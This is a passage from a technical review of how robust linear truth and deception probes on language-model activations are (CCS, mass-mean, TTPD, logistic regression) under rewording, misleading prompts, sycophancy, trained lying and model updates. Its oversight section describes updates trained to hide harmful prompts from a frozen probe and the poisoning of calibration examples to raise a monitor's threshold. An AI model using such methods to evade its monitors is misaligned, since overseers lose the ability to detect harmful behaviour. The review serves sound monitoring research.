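This comparison also doesn't show whether a probe still works after instruction tuning. The researchers trained a new probe on each model, so a tuned model's better scores show that CCS found a more consistent direction in that model. The base model's direction might have worked just as well on the tuned model or failed completely. Testing this would require applying the base model's CCS probe, unchanged, to the tuned model and recalculating PC and CI. The probes also separated harmful statements from safe ones, so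 any conclusion about truth is an inference.

### Rewording and familiarity

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested changes meant to preserve a statement's meaning. They added increasing amounts of typos and stray punctuation, translated statements into French and Spanish, and rearranged sentences into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, as in "Much to learn, you still have." They also tested negation, which does change the meaning, and reversed the labels to match.

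They measured how unfamiliar the result was by its perplexity. For a text of *N* tokens *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, this is

PPL = exp[−(1/*N*) Σᵢ log P(*u*ᵢ | *u*₁, …, *u*ᵢ₋₁)],

where P is the probability the model gives each token after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. To check the measure, the researchers used OLMo, a model with public training data, and found that statements with low perplexity shared more word sequences with that data.

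Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each altered dataset and tested them on other statements altered in the same way. They compared a linear probe equivalent to logistic regression, a small neural network, and the model's own answer when asked whether the statement was true. On simple statements in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, all three had an AUROC of at least 0.96 before any rewording. All three lost AUROC as perplexity rose, with slopes of −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the neural network and −0.64 for the model's answer. The neural network, though more flexible, was therefore no more robust than the linear probe, but both probes degraded less than the model's answers.

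The neural network's AUROC also fell on three question-answering datasets, most steeply on MMLU's exam questions. Restricting MMLU to questions the model answered correctly raised AUROC but did not make its decline less steep, so a model can answer a question correctly and still represent the answer's truth in a way that depends on the wording. Truth remained easy to detect in sociology and marketing, but in world history it was easy to detect at first and then quickly became harder. Familiarity with a subject didn't explain the difference, because detection also degraded sharply in some subjects with low perplexity.

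The slopes are useful for comparing conditions but hard to convert into a drop in AUROC. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but several are below −1, which is impossible in a regression with one predictor if both variables are standardised. The slopes must therefore be scaled some other way, and a slope of −0.43 doesn't mean that AUROC fell by 0.43.

With the neural-network probe, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct degraded fastest of all the models, with a slope of −1.53, while Gemma-3 4B barely changed, at −0.07. This seems to conflict with the finding of Bao and colleagues that truth directions are most consistent in capable models, but the two results concern different changes. "Not" is one of the most common words in English, so a better model should understand it better. Text full of misplaced punctuation is rare, and size may not help much with it. The slope also doesn't account for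 a probe's starting AUROC, and a probe that starts high can drop further.

### Is the probe or the representation at fault?

Bao and colleagues attribute the failure on negated statements to the model, because the same simple probes fail in weak models and succeed in strong ones. Haller and colleagues instead blame the probe's training, because negation did not lower AUROC when they trained the neural network probe on negated statements.

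Both observations can be true in the TTPD model. If *r* is 1.5, the affirmative-only probe in the earlier example has an AUROC of 0.14 on negated statements, while a new probe trained on negated statements gets almost 1. The language model represents the truth of both kinds of statement equally clearly, but in different directions. In that sense the inconsistency is in the language model, as Bao and colleagues say, but training on both kinds of statement is enough to find the direction they share. The success of a probe trained only on negated statements doesn't show that a shared direction exists, so it can't replace a test on both kinds together.

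Typos and unusual word order, by contrast, lowered AUROC even for new probes trained on the altered text. Haller and colleagues conclude that the model's representation of truth itself degraded. For these changes, AUROC fell roughly in proportion to the rise in perplexity, but translation hardly raised perplexity and yet lowered AUROC more than the other changes did. Perplexity therefore does not reliably predict when a probe will do badly on a new kind of text.

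The losses have two other possible causes. A typo in a city's name can remove information the model needs, in which case nothing is wrong with its representation of truth. The probes also read only the last token. Yoda's word order puts a different word at the end of the sentence, and the truth signal could be clearer at another position. Placing typos only in words that don't affect the statement's truth would help test the first explanation, and using a probe that reads several tokens would help test the second.

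TTPD, or mass-mean with a balanced training set, can handle a truth direction that changes under negation, but none of the four methods can recover a signal that is no longer in the activations it reads. Haller and colleagues did not test mass-mean, TTPD or CCS, so we don't know which of them loses least as the signal fades. CCS lost the most when pruning weakened the signal, which suggests it would lose the most here too.

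### Prompts that mislead the model

CCS has done better when a prompt changes the model's answer but not the question. In an older test, researchers trained CCS on ordinary questions, froze it, and then added misleading text to the prompts. Two of the additions were the question "What is the incorrect answer?", placed before or after the original question. The other two mentioned one of the answer choices in advance, without indicating whether it was right.

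The contrast was largest in UnifiedQA, an older question-answering model. Putting a request for the incorrect answer before the question cut the model's accuracy from 85% to 27%, while CCS's accuracy fell only from 81% to 80%. CCS and the model then disagreed on 70% of the questions, and CCS was right in 86% of those cases. On the original prompts, CCS was right in only 51% of disagreements, so a disagreement there was not evidence that the model's answer was false.

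UnifiedQA mostly followed this prompt's instruction to answer wrongly, while its activations still distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This fits Haller and colleagues' finding that probes degraded more slowly than the model's own answers, although the changes they tested were very different. Misspelling a statement can weaken the model's representation of it, while an instruction to answer wrongly may affect only how the model uses that representation.

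Supervised probes were also robust to the misleading prompts, and were generally more accurate on them than CCS. The robustness depended on the model, and CCS was most stable on T5 and on UnifiedQA, a fine-tuned version of T5. In DeBERTa, mentioning the wrong answer before the question brought the accuracy of the model and of every kind of probe below 31%. There were only two possible answers, so the probes did far worse than guessing and mostly chose the wrong answer that the prompt had mentioned.

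## Which methods survive new topics, contexts and tasks?

A probe trained on one set of simple facts usually works on another, at least in a large model, and the choice of method makes little difference. All probes do worse when the situation calls for a false answer, for example when a user expects agreement. Training on a wider set of labelled examples often fixes this for supervised probes. CCS is unsupervised, so it can't use those labels, and it also fails when another feature of the text stands out more than truth.

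### Logistic regression, mass-mean and CCS on new topics

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark trained all three kinds of probe on statements about cities or pairs of numbers, then tested them on other topics, such as Spanish words and companies. They used LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the smallest model, mass-mean probes did worse than the other two. In the larger models, the three were about equally accurate, and every probe trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish words.

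Plots of the activations suggest why model size mattered. In the 7B model, statements about numbers clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70B model, the direction was the same for both.

Adding opposite statements to the training data improved transfer. For statements about cities, most of the gain was on other negated statements, as expected. But adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also helped on datasets with very different sentences, perhaps because the probe could no longer rely on features that correlated with truth in only one of the two sets.

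Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the plausibility of the text could explain the results. They trained probes on nonfactual text to distinguish the most likely next word from the hundredth most likely. These probes did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements are less probable than false ones, so the truth probes must have used more than plausibility.

The methods differed more in their effect on the model's answers. In the experiment on Spanish words described earlier, where 1 is the full effect, the mass-mean probe trained on affirmative and negated statements about cities scored 0.85 in the 13B model, compared with 0.33 for logistic regression and 0.31 for CCS. In the 70B model, the scores were 0.81, 0.61 and 0.55, respectively. However, the 70B mass-mean probe classified statements poorly, and the researchers could not explain why. A direction's effect on the model's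 answers therefore doesn't reliably indicate its accuracy as a probe.

### Alice, who is right, and Bob, who errs

Unlike those experiments, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) included prompts that pushed the model towards a false answer. The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, making 96 models. Each one learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error if it contained Bob. In addition problems with Bob's name, for example, the model had to accept a sum if its first digit was one too high, so it would accept 25 + 13 = 48 and reject 25 + 13 = 38.

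Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's prompts and applied them unchanged to Bob's. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model gives, so a probe could learn either one. A probe that learned the model's answer would repeat the errors the model makes on Bob's prompts.

They measured success as the share of a gap that the probe recovered:

recovered share = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

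The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. In a harder version of the test, the probes were trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest ones. The floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.70 recovered half the gap.

| Method | Input | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
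|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | prompt | 81% | 68% |
| Mass-mean | prompt | 76% | 69% |
| Mass-mean with covariance correction | prompt | 73% | 60% |
| Logistic regression | contrast pair | 89% | 75% |
| Mass-mean | contrast pair | 85% | 72% |
| CCS | contrast pair | 66% | 54% |
| CRC-TPC | contrast pair | 66% | 54% |

Every method recovered more than half the gap, even on the hard questions. The supervised methods did better with contrast pairs than without, so pairs help whether or not a probe has labels. With the same pairs, logistic regression recovered about 20 points more than CCS. The covariance correction made mass-mean worse, as expected on a new kind of question.

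Mallen and colleagues also trained CCS as its inventors intended, on all the questions, Alice's and Bob's, easy and hard. Its recovered share on Bob's hard questions fell from 54% to 15%, even though they used correct labels to decide which end of the direction meant "true". CRC-TPC fell to 36%. A likely reason is that Bob's answers also come in consistent opposites, and Farquhar and colleagues proved that the CCS loss can't distinguish one consistent property from another. Alice's easy questions gave CCS cleaner data, but labels are available for those questions anyway.

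Varying the prompts' wording had an even larger effect. The next table shows the easy-to-hard test in one model, Mistral 7B. The prompts used a single wording, a mixture of at least ten wordings, or a mixture in which every prompt ended by asking whether the statement was factually correct.

| Method | Input | Single wording | Mixed wordings | Mixed, with the same ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | prompt | 63% | 70% | 57% |
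| Mass-mean | prompt | 74% | 74% | 78% |
| Logistic regression | contrast pair | 87% | 83% | 65% |
| Mass-mean | contrast pair | 87% | 71% | 78% |
| CCS | contrast pair | 67% | −1% | 52% |
| CRC-TPC | contrast pair | 59% | 6% | 64% |

With mixed wordings, CCS recovered none of the gap, while logistic regression on the same pairs recovered 83%. Labels allow a probe to ignore differences in wording, but CCS and CRC-TPC rely on prominent structure in the pairs, and varied wording adds structure unrelated to truth.

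In the middle layers, supervised probes usually tracked the correct answer, but in later layers some tracked whatever the model was about to output, including Bob's errors. CCS and CRC-TPC rarely did this. Their AUROC on Alice's easy questions was also a good predictor of their AUROC on Bob's hard ones, more so than for supervised probes. To avoid the later layers, Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer whose AUROC on Alice's questions was at least 95% of the way from 0.5 to the best layer's.

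Updating all the weights instead of using LoRA lowered the share recovered in the easy-to-hard test from 68% to 57% for mass-mean and from 68% to 63% for logistic regression, but raised it from 53% to 58% for CCS.

### When another feature stands out more than truth

Canavan and colleagues studied prominent features directly. The methods they tested included CCS, CRC-TPC and an "easy-to-hard" supervised probe, which they trained only on labelled "larger than" statements and applied to harder tasks. This probe simulates a case where an overseer can label simple facts but not the task at hand.

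One test gave Llama 3.1 8B two solutions to a school maths problem, one of them correct, and a claim about which was better. The researchers gave one solution, chosen at random, one of three features: agreement from a professor in the prompt, extra punctuation or a change of tense. The professor's agreement reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed it by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. The professor's opinion was probably the most prominent of the three in the model's activations.

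They also used fact-checked public statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, every method's verdicts matched political leaning better than accuracy, except those of probes that combined many principal components. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods' verdicts matched toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness. An 8-billion-parameter model may not have learned whether many political claims are accurate, which could explain part of the first result.

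The easy-to-hard probe failed in both cases, even though it was trained with labels. Statements about which number is larger have no political leaning, so training on them can't teach a probe to ignore it. To reduce the professor's influence on CCS and CRC-TPC, Canavan and colleagues also tried Cluster-Norm, which groups similar contrast pairs and normalises each group separately. It gave no appreciable improvement.

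Unbalanced training data had less consistent effects. In theory, the normalisation step in CCS removes the truth signal if the training claims are all correct or all incorrect. CCS and CRC-TPC did get much worse when trained only on correct maths solutions, but when trained only on incorrect ones, they did at least as well as with balanced data. Canavan and colleagues could not explain the second result.

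In a more realistic test, probes had to identify malicious sequences of computer commands. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method trained on them without labels exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe wasn't trained on these sequences, so the imbalance couldn't affect it. It reached 0.87 in Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 in the 8B model, where CCS reached 0.75 with balanced data. As Marks and Tegmark found with simple facts, labels from one topic were more useful for another in the larger model.

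### From false statements to lies

An overseer also needs a truth probe to work across different kinds of falsehood. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics. They compared how well logistic regression, mass-mean and covariance-corrected mass-mean probes transferred between these kinds, and chose logistic regression. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. For example, the probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on facts about the world.

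These probes did little better than chance on two kinds of lying, with AUROCs of about 0.55. The first was sycophancy. The researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again after a user with impressive credentials had stated an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. In the second, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. False statements therefore followed the instruction, and the researchers counted true ones as lies.

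A probe trained on this reversed kind of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the other kinds of truth. It fell below chance because the "honest" examples in its training data were the false statements. A probe that learned only literal truth from these labels would rank ordinary facts backwards and score near 0. A probe that learned only whether the model was following the instruction would score near 0.5, since ordinary facts come with no such instruction. The actual score suggests that the probe learned a mixture of the two.

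Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the kinds together. It did about as well on each kind as the best probe trained on a single kind, so a shared direction exists even though most of the single-kind probes didn't find it. But that direction can't represent only literal truth, because the probe correctly classified true statements as lies when the prompt called for dishonesty. Checking whether a statement is true may therefore require a different probe from checking whether the model is being honest.

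The ordinary cosine similarity between two probes' weights was a poor guide to whether one would work in place of the other. It was near zero for most pairs of kinds, including definitions and facts about the world. Ying and colleagues used a version that takes account of how the activations vary:

cos_Σ(**w**₁, **w**₂) = **w**₁ᵀ**Σw**₂ / √[(**w**₁ᵀ**Σw**₁)(**w**₂ᵀ**Σw**₂)],

where **Σ** is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Suppose the first of two unrelated activations has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 0.01. Probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, but their scores have a correlation of 0.83, because the activation on which they disagree hardly varies.

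Across pairs of datasets, the new measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. A low cosine similarity between old and new logistic-regression weights after a model update is therefore weak evidence that the old probe has stopped working. The new measure requires training a second probe on the new data, so it is more useful for explaining a transfer failure than for predicting one.

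Post-training seems to make sycophancy harder to detect with probes trained on other kinds of truth. Probes trained on four of these kinds detected sycophancy with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Qwen models showed the same pattern only with stronger regularisation. Ying and colleagues trained separate probes on each version, so they did not test whether a probe trained on a base model would work as well on its chat version.

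### When two labels coincide in training

Below-chance scores can look like evidence that a model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows that they can also come from the probe's training labels. In this experiment the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell the truth to an ally and the opposite to a rival. It answers with a letter, using a code that changes on every trial. Four invented trials show which labels coincide:

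| Who asks | True bit | Prescribed answer | Code | Prescribed letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ally | 1 | 1 | L = 0, K = 1 | K |
| ally | 0 | 0 | B = 0, T = 1 | B |
| rival | 1 | 0 | L = 0, K = 1 | L |
| rival | 0 | 1 | T = 0, B = 1 | B |

In the ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same. A probe trained on these two trials gets identical labels whether the researcher means to detect truth or the prescribed answer, and nothing in the data favours one reading. In the rival trials the two labels are opposites. A probe that tracks the prescribed answer gives the fourth trial a higher score than the third, so its AUROC is 1 for the prescribed answer and 0 for the truth. In general, for any probe on the rival trials,

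AUROC for the true bit + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1.

The changing code also means the probe can't be detecting only which letter comes next, as it might if the model always answered "1" with the same letter.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B on this game until it answered falsely in every rival trial tested. Logistic-regression probes trained on the model's last layer in ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials. Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth was recoverable. However, these probes had about twice as many training examples, including labelled rival trials, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the labels.

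The ambiguity doesn't always reverse a probe. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and the ally-trained probes still scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. In the models whose probes reversed, the same kind of probe usually worked perfectly in earlier layers. This matches the Alice and Bob experiments, where supervised probes tracked the correct answer in middle layers and sometimes tracked the model's output in later ones.

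A score below 0.5 is therefore not enough to show that a model no longer represents truth. The deception probes described earlier, which scored below chance after reinforcement learning, might have done so for a similar reason, but Jayabahu did not rerun that experiment.

Retraining a probe can itself make it fail. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different instructions about deceiving rivals. Probes retrained on ally trials for each instruction had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, while a single probe trained on a reference instruction and then frozen scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For the instruction with the largest gap, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same trials, although both were perfect on held-out ally trials. A retrained probe's failure therefore doesn't show that the information is gone, unless the probe's training data could separate truth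 from the alternatives.

Training on allies and rivals removed one ambiguity, but the resulting direction, once frozen, did not work for every way of arriving at the bit. The original prompt stated the bit, so the probes might have been detecting a copy of it. Jayabahu therefore made a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A new probe trained on both kinds of trial could detect the computed bit only in deeper layers, which is evidence against simple copying. But in the reward-trained Gemma model, a direction frozen on the original game scored as low as 0.282 on the new one, while new probes reached 1.000.

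### Documents and other context

Many applications put a document in front of the statement the probe reads. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured how this changes the truth direction in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, they subtracted the activation for a false reply from the activation for a true reply, once with a relevant document and once without, and compared the two difference vectors.

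The angle between the vectors was nearly 90 degrees in early layers, shrank in the middle layers, and then levelled off or grew again. In Llama-3.1-8B it was smallest at about layer 15. Documents that contradicted what the model had learned in training rotated the vector more than documents that agreed with it, and in three of the models this rotation kept growing in later layers. A probe trained on bare statements may therefore be least reliable when a document contradicts what the model has learned, and a middle layer is again the safest choice for the probe.

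Context also tended to lengthen the vector. In the last layer of the Llama model, its squared length rose by 1% to 34%, depending on the dataset. A longer vector doesn't guarantee better classification, because the spread within each class may grow too. Adarsh and colleagues produced the true and false replies by telling the model to support or refute the statement, so some of the vector's change in direction may reflect how the model represents that instruction. Testing a frozen probe with and without the documents would show how much the change in direction reduces accuracy.

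### Statements that are neither true nor false

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue for a third class from a definition of what a model knows. A statement φ is true for a model with knowledge *K* if P(φ | *K*) reaches a threshold, false if P(not φ | *K*) reaches a separate threshold, and neither if both fall short. For example, if a model's support is 0.2 for "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" and 0.3 for its negation, and both thresholds are 0.7, the statement belongs in the third class. A two-class probe cannot represent this case because it requires the two numbers to add up to 1.

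A study of 16 models, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, found that the signal for "neither true nor false" was distinct from the signals for true and false. The true and false signals were also not exact opposites. Common two-class probes failed to find a direction that transferred reliably, and sometimes did worse than asking the model directly.

Their own probe uses every token of a statement instead of only the last. It combines three classifiers, one for each class, and returns a set of possible labels. Conformal prediction ensures that this set contains the correct label at least a chosen percentage of the time, such as 90%. This guarantee assumes that new statements resemble those used to calibrate the probe, so it can fail on a new topic.

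The invented names leave some doubt about what the "neither" signal represents. A classifier could recognise that "Staakess" is an unfamiliar word without detecting anything about truth. Canavan and colleagues' tests avoid this problem because they include real questions with no settled answer. The tests mix solutions to maths problems with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good probe should score the maths solutions near the extremes and the opinions near the middle.

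One test used maths solutions and political opinions, and measured the share of the total variance in scores that came from variation among the maths solutions, weighting the two groups equally. If both groups have the same average score, and the variance is 4 for the maths solutions and 1 for the opinions, the share is 80%; if their distributions are identical, it is 50%. In Llama 3.1 70B, every label-free and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, although some ranked the maths solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. CCS mostly separated the maths solutions from the political opinions.

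A supervised probe trained to give opinions a score of 0.5 did much better. So a two-class probe can learn to give undecided statements a middle score without a third class, if someone labels examples of them. But a score of 0.5 would not distinguish a matter of opinion from a fact the model doesn't know.

### Which failures can labels fix?

CCS failed on mixed wordings and on Alice's and Bob's combined questions because it lacked labels. The activations contained the answer, and supervised probes found much more of it. Missing labels also explain some of CCS's trouble with prominent features, but there the labels must come from the task itself, since labelled number comparisons did not stop a probe from following political leaning. An overseer who can't label the task therefore risks this failure with both supervised and unsupervised probes.

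Narrow training data explains the reversed probes in the ally-and-rival game and the failures on sycophancy. Supervised probes failed in these ways even with perfectly accurate labels, and adding examples in which truth differs from the feature that had tracked it in training fixed the failures. The choice between logistic regression and mass-mean matters less here than the choice of examples. TTPD's structure suits such cases because it separates a general truth direction from one that reverses, but it does so only for negation. Researchers could in principle replace its "affirmative or negated" label with "ally or rival", although none of these studies tried it. Collecting the examples is the harder problem, because an overseer may have no labelled lies from a model that nobody has yet caught lying.

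More labels of the same kind would not expose either problem. A probe can score perfectly on held-out examples from the dataset it was trained on and still rank new examples backwards, as the retrained probe did in Jayabahu's experiment. This affects every method, because we can't tell from accuracy alone whether a probe detects truth or a feature that always accompanies it in the test data.

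## Should robustness decide which probe is used for oversight?

Robustness should be one factor in choosing a probe for oversight, but not the only one. A more accurate probe can still be the better choice after an update weakens it, and a probe can be stable because it detects something other than truth. No one has yet tested frozen probes from all four methods on the same model updates, so any ranking by robustness would be partly guesswork.

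### The case for a standard test

A developer can train a probe once and then update the model many times. Shire and Kim describe an overseer who sets a probe's threshold and then receives a new version of the model on someone else's schedule. They treat this as an assumption, so their study doesn't show how often it happens. But fine-tuning and compression are routine, and neither updates the probe.

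A stale probe still returns a score for every input, so the overseer has to test it on examples with known answers to find out whether it has failed. The overseer could still miss a failure by using the wrong measure. None of Shire and Kim's 18 tests met Duan's criteria for a failed probe, which use only AUROC, even though false positives rose fifteenfold in one of them.

An attacker could make the failure harder to notice. Shire and Kim trained updates to hide one category of harmful prompt at a time from a frozen probe. For one of the three categories, the updates cut detection in three of five runs without triggering the AUROC criteria or a check that estimates the false-positive rate. A test on labelled harmful prompts from every category caught all three of those runs, but they added it after seeing the results.

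The stored examples need protection too. Suppose a 1% threshold is re-set using 1,000 harmless prompts, and an attacker replaces ten of them with the harmful prompts that the probe scores highest. Those ten become the top-scoring 1%, so the threshold rises to their level. In Shire and Kim's tests, the probe then flagged less than 2% of harmful prompts.

Some researchers already choose probes for their robustness to new inputs. Ying and colleagues picked their method, layer and token positions by average AUROC across different kinds of truth. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) prioritizes performance on new kinds of data over familiar data, because earlier truth probes had failed on negation. A standard test would let researchers also choose probes for their robustness to changes in the model.

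### When is the more robust probe better?

Suppose probe A has an AUROC of 0.95 and falls to 0.85 after an update, while probe B starts at 0.90 and falls to 0.89. If the overseer notices the update, they can refit either probe and restore its original score. Let *q* be the probability that an update has happened without anyone noticing. The expected scores are

A: 0.95 − 0.10*q* and B: 0.90 − 0.01*q*.

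The two expected scores are equal when *q* = 0.05/0.09, or about 56%. Below that, A's is higher, even though A loses ten times as much as B. By this measure, an overseer who usually notices updates should therefore prefer A.

The calculation leaves out the false-positive rate, which can change the answer. It also treats every point of AUROC as equally valuable, although the cost of an error depends on what the probe is for. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, because attacks are rare and false alarms affect many users. With one false-positive rate and one miss rate, their weights give

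weighted error = (50 × false-positive rate + 5 × miss rate) / 55.

The next table applies this to the two probes, assuming normally distributed scores with equal spread and thresholds set for 1% false positives before the update. Probe A's harmless scores do not change with the update. For Probe B, the table shows two cases after the update, one with its harmless scores unchanged and one with all its scores raised by one standard deviation.

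| Probe | AUROC | False positives | Missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before | 0.95 | 1.0% | 50% | 5.5% |
| A, after | 0.85 | 1.0% | 81% | 8.2% |
| B, before | 0.90 | 1.0% | 70% | 7.2% |
| B, after, no shift | 0.89 | 1.0% | 72% | 7.5% |
| B, after, scores raised | 0.89 | 9.2% | 34% | 11.5% |

Without a shift, B becomes the better choice only when *q* exceeds about 70%, rather than 56%. With the shift, A is better both before and after the update, so B is not the better choice at any value of *q*, even though its AUROC barely changed. The relative weight given to false alarms and misses matters just as much. If they counted equally, the shifted version of B would be far better than A after the update, because it misses far fewer attacks.

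The example also assumes that the overseer knows in advance how much each probe will lose. For most combinations of method and update, no one has measured this.

### Why not refit the probe after every update?

If refitting is easy, an overseer could train a new probe after each update and choose the most accurate method. Refitting is easy for simple factual statements because their labels can be reused. "Paris is in France" stays true when the model changes, so the overseer only has to run the same labelled statements through the new model. Refitting is harder for rare behaviour such as lying, because the overseer may have only a few confirmed examples.

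Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) studied this situation in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They trained probes to detect spam emails from Gemma-2-9B's activations and dishonest answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's. Using one to ten positive examples per probe, they compared training on an equal number of negative examples with training on many more (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). The table shows the average gain from the extra negatives for the five best probes.

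| Test | Change in AUROC | Change in detection at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| spam emails | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| dishonest answers | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| spam text messages, after training on emails | +0.012 | −3.1 points |

Extra negatives thus helped on the kind of data used for training, but not reliably on a new kind. Tyagi and Heimersheim did not test mass-mean, but its formula suggests how much it could gain. If each activation has a variance of σ² within a class, the error in the difference between the class averages has a variance of

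σ²(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₀),

where *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With five of each, this is 0.4σ². With five positives and 1,750 negatives, it is about 0.2σ², the same as with ten of each. Adding negatives to a balanced set can therefore help the mass-mean direction at most as much as doubling both classes.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o mini write more spam examples. Doubling the number of spam examples this way helped about as much as doubling it with real ones, but using ten or twenty times as many generally made the probes worse. Probes that compare an input with each class's average activation got much worse, perhaps because near-identical examples skewed the average. A mass-mean probe depends on the same averages, so it might have the same problem.

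A handful of examples may be enough to train a probe, but it isn't enough to check one. A new probe that catches ten out of ten held-out lies could still have a true detection rate as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. Tyagi and Heimersheim could measure performance well because they had much larger test sets. Their examples of dishonesty were also the model's own answers, and an updated model might lie differently. Refitting reduces the need for a robust probe, but the overseer still has to notice the update and have enough examples to test the refitted probe.

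CCS can be refit without labels, which should make it useful when labels are scarce. But the result of each refit depends on a new random start, and the overseer has to work out again which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues used test labels to decide this, which an overseer without labels can't do.

Comparing the new probe with the old one on the same statements would be one way to determine the new probe's orientation. The new probe has the same orientation if the two agree on nearly all statements, and is reversed if they disagree on nearly all. Agreement near 50% would suggest that at least one of them no longer tracks truth. The comparison works only if the old probe still tracks truth after the update. Duan's label-free realignment would avoid both the random start and the question of orientation, though it requires the old model.

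### Stability from keywords

A probe that recognised only alarming words could survive almost any update, and would then win a robustness contest without detecting harm.

*False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious prompts had mostly learned the phrasing of instructions and particular trigger words. In one set of tests, the probes correctly classified 99% to 100% of the prompts in four malicious datasets, but only 18% to 37% after the researchers cleaned the prompts to control for surface patterns.

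A text-only baseline like the one Tsatsos used can show how much of a probe's performance could come from wording. Researchers can also design a test of truth probes so that no single word predicts the label, for example by using every city and every country equally often in true and false statements.

CCS can be stable and wrong for a different reason. On COPA, Schouten and Bloem's eigenvalue version of CCS reliably finds a direction that tracks whether events are pleasant, and its accuracy is close to chance. A robustness test should therefore require a minimum accuracy before counting stability in a probe's favor, as Duan did.

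### Some changes should alter the score

A probe that gives every statement a score of 0.5 is perfectly stable but useless. A good probe's verdict should reverse when "Paris is in France" is changed to "Paris is not in France", because the new statement is false, and stay the same when it is reworded as "Paris is located in France".

A test can separately measure how often a probe's verdict stays the same after harmless rewording and how often it reverses after a change in truth. A probe that ignores "not" would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second. If the test counted only changed verdicts, this probe would look like the most robust one available. Sadiekh and colleagues' "ttt" control adds a check that the meaning of "not" causes the reversal, rather than the presence of an extra word.

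If fine-tuning teaches a model a false fact, a probe meant to show what the model represents as true should change its score for that fact, but a probe meant to show what is actually true should not. A robustness test should therefore separate results on facts that the fine-tuning contradicted from results on unrelated facts, where neither probe's verdicts should change.

### When the ranking depends on the change

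A probe that is robust to one change may be fragile under another. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained probes to detect malicious prompts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then added either about three small typing errors, mostly near the end of the message, or a typo in every second word. The table shows how each change affected the share of malicious prompts detected at a 1% false-positive rate.

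| Probe | What it reads | Errors near the end | Typos throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | last token | −12.0 points | −6.9 points |
| linear | average of the last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| neural network | average over all tokens | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| attention | weighted average over all tokens | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| MultiMax | highest-scoring tokens | −0.5 | −3.9 |

The neural network that averaged over all tokens degraded least when a few typos fell near the end of the message and most when half the words contained one. A typo rotated the activation at its own token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but the effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. Typos near the end therefore had the most effect on the probe that read only the last token. Averaging over the whole message diluted a few typos but offered little protection against many.

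The choice of classifier mattered less than which tokens it read. A neural network that read only the last token lost 12.5 points when there were errors near the end, about as much as the linear probe did. Most truth probes also read the last token, so someone testing robustness could mistake a poor choice of token for a weakness in logistic regression or mass-mean.

David and colleagues reduced the linear probe's loss in detection to 0.6 points by adding a fixed passage of about 30 tokens after the message. They retrained the probe on the activation at the end of that passage, where the typos had less influence. Training the original kind of probe on messages with typos left a loss of 3.7 points. Measuring only AUROC would have hidden much of the original problem, because AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993 when detection fell by 12 points.

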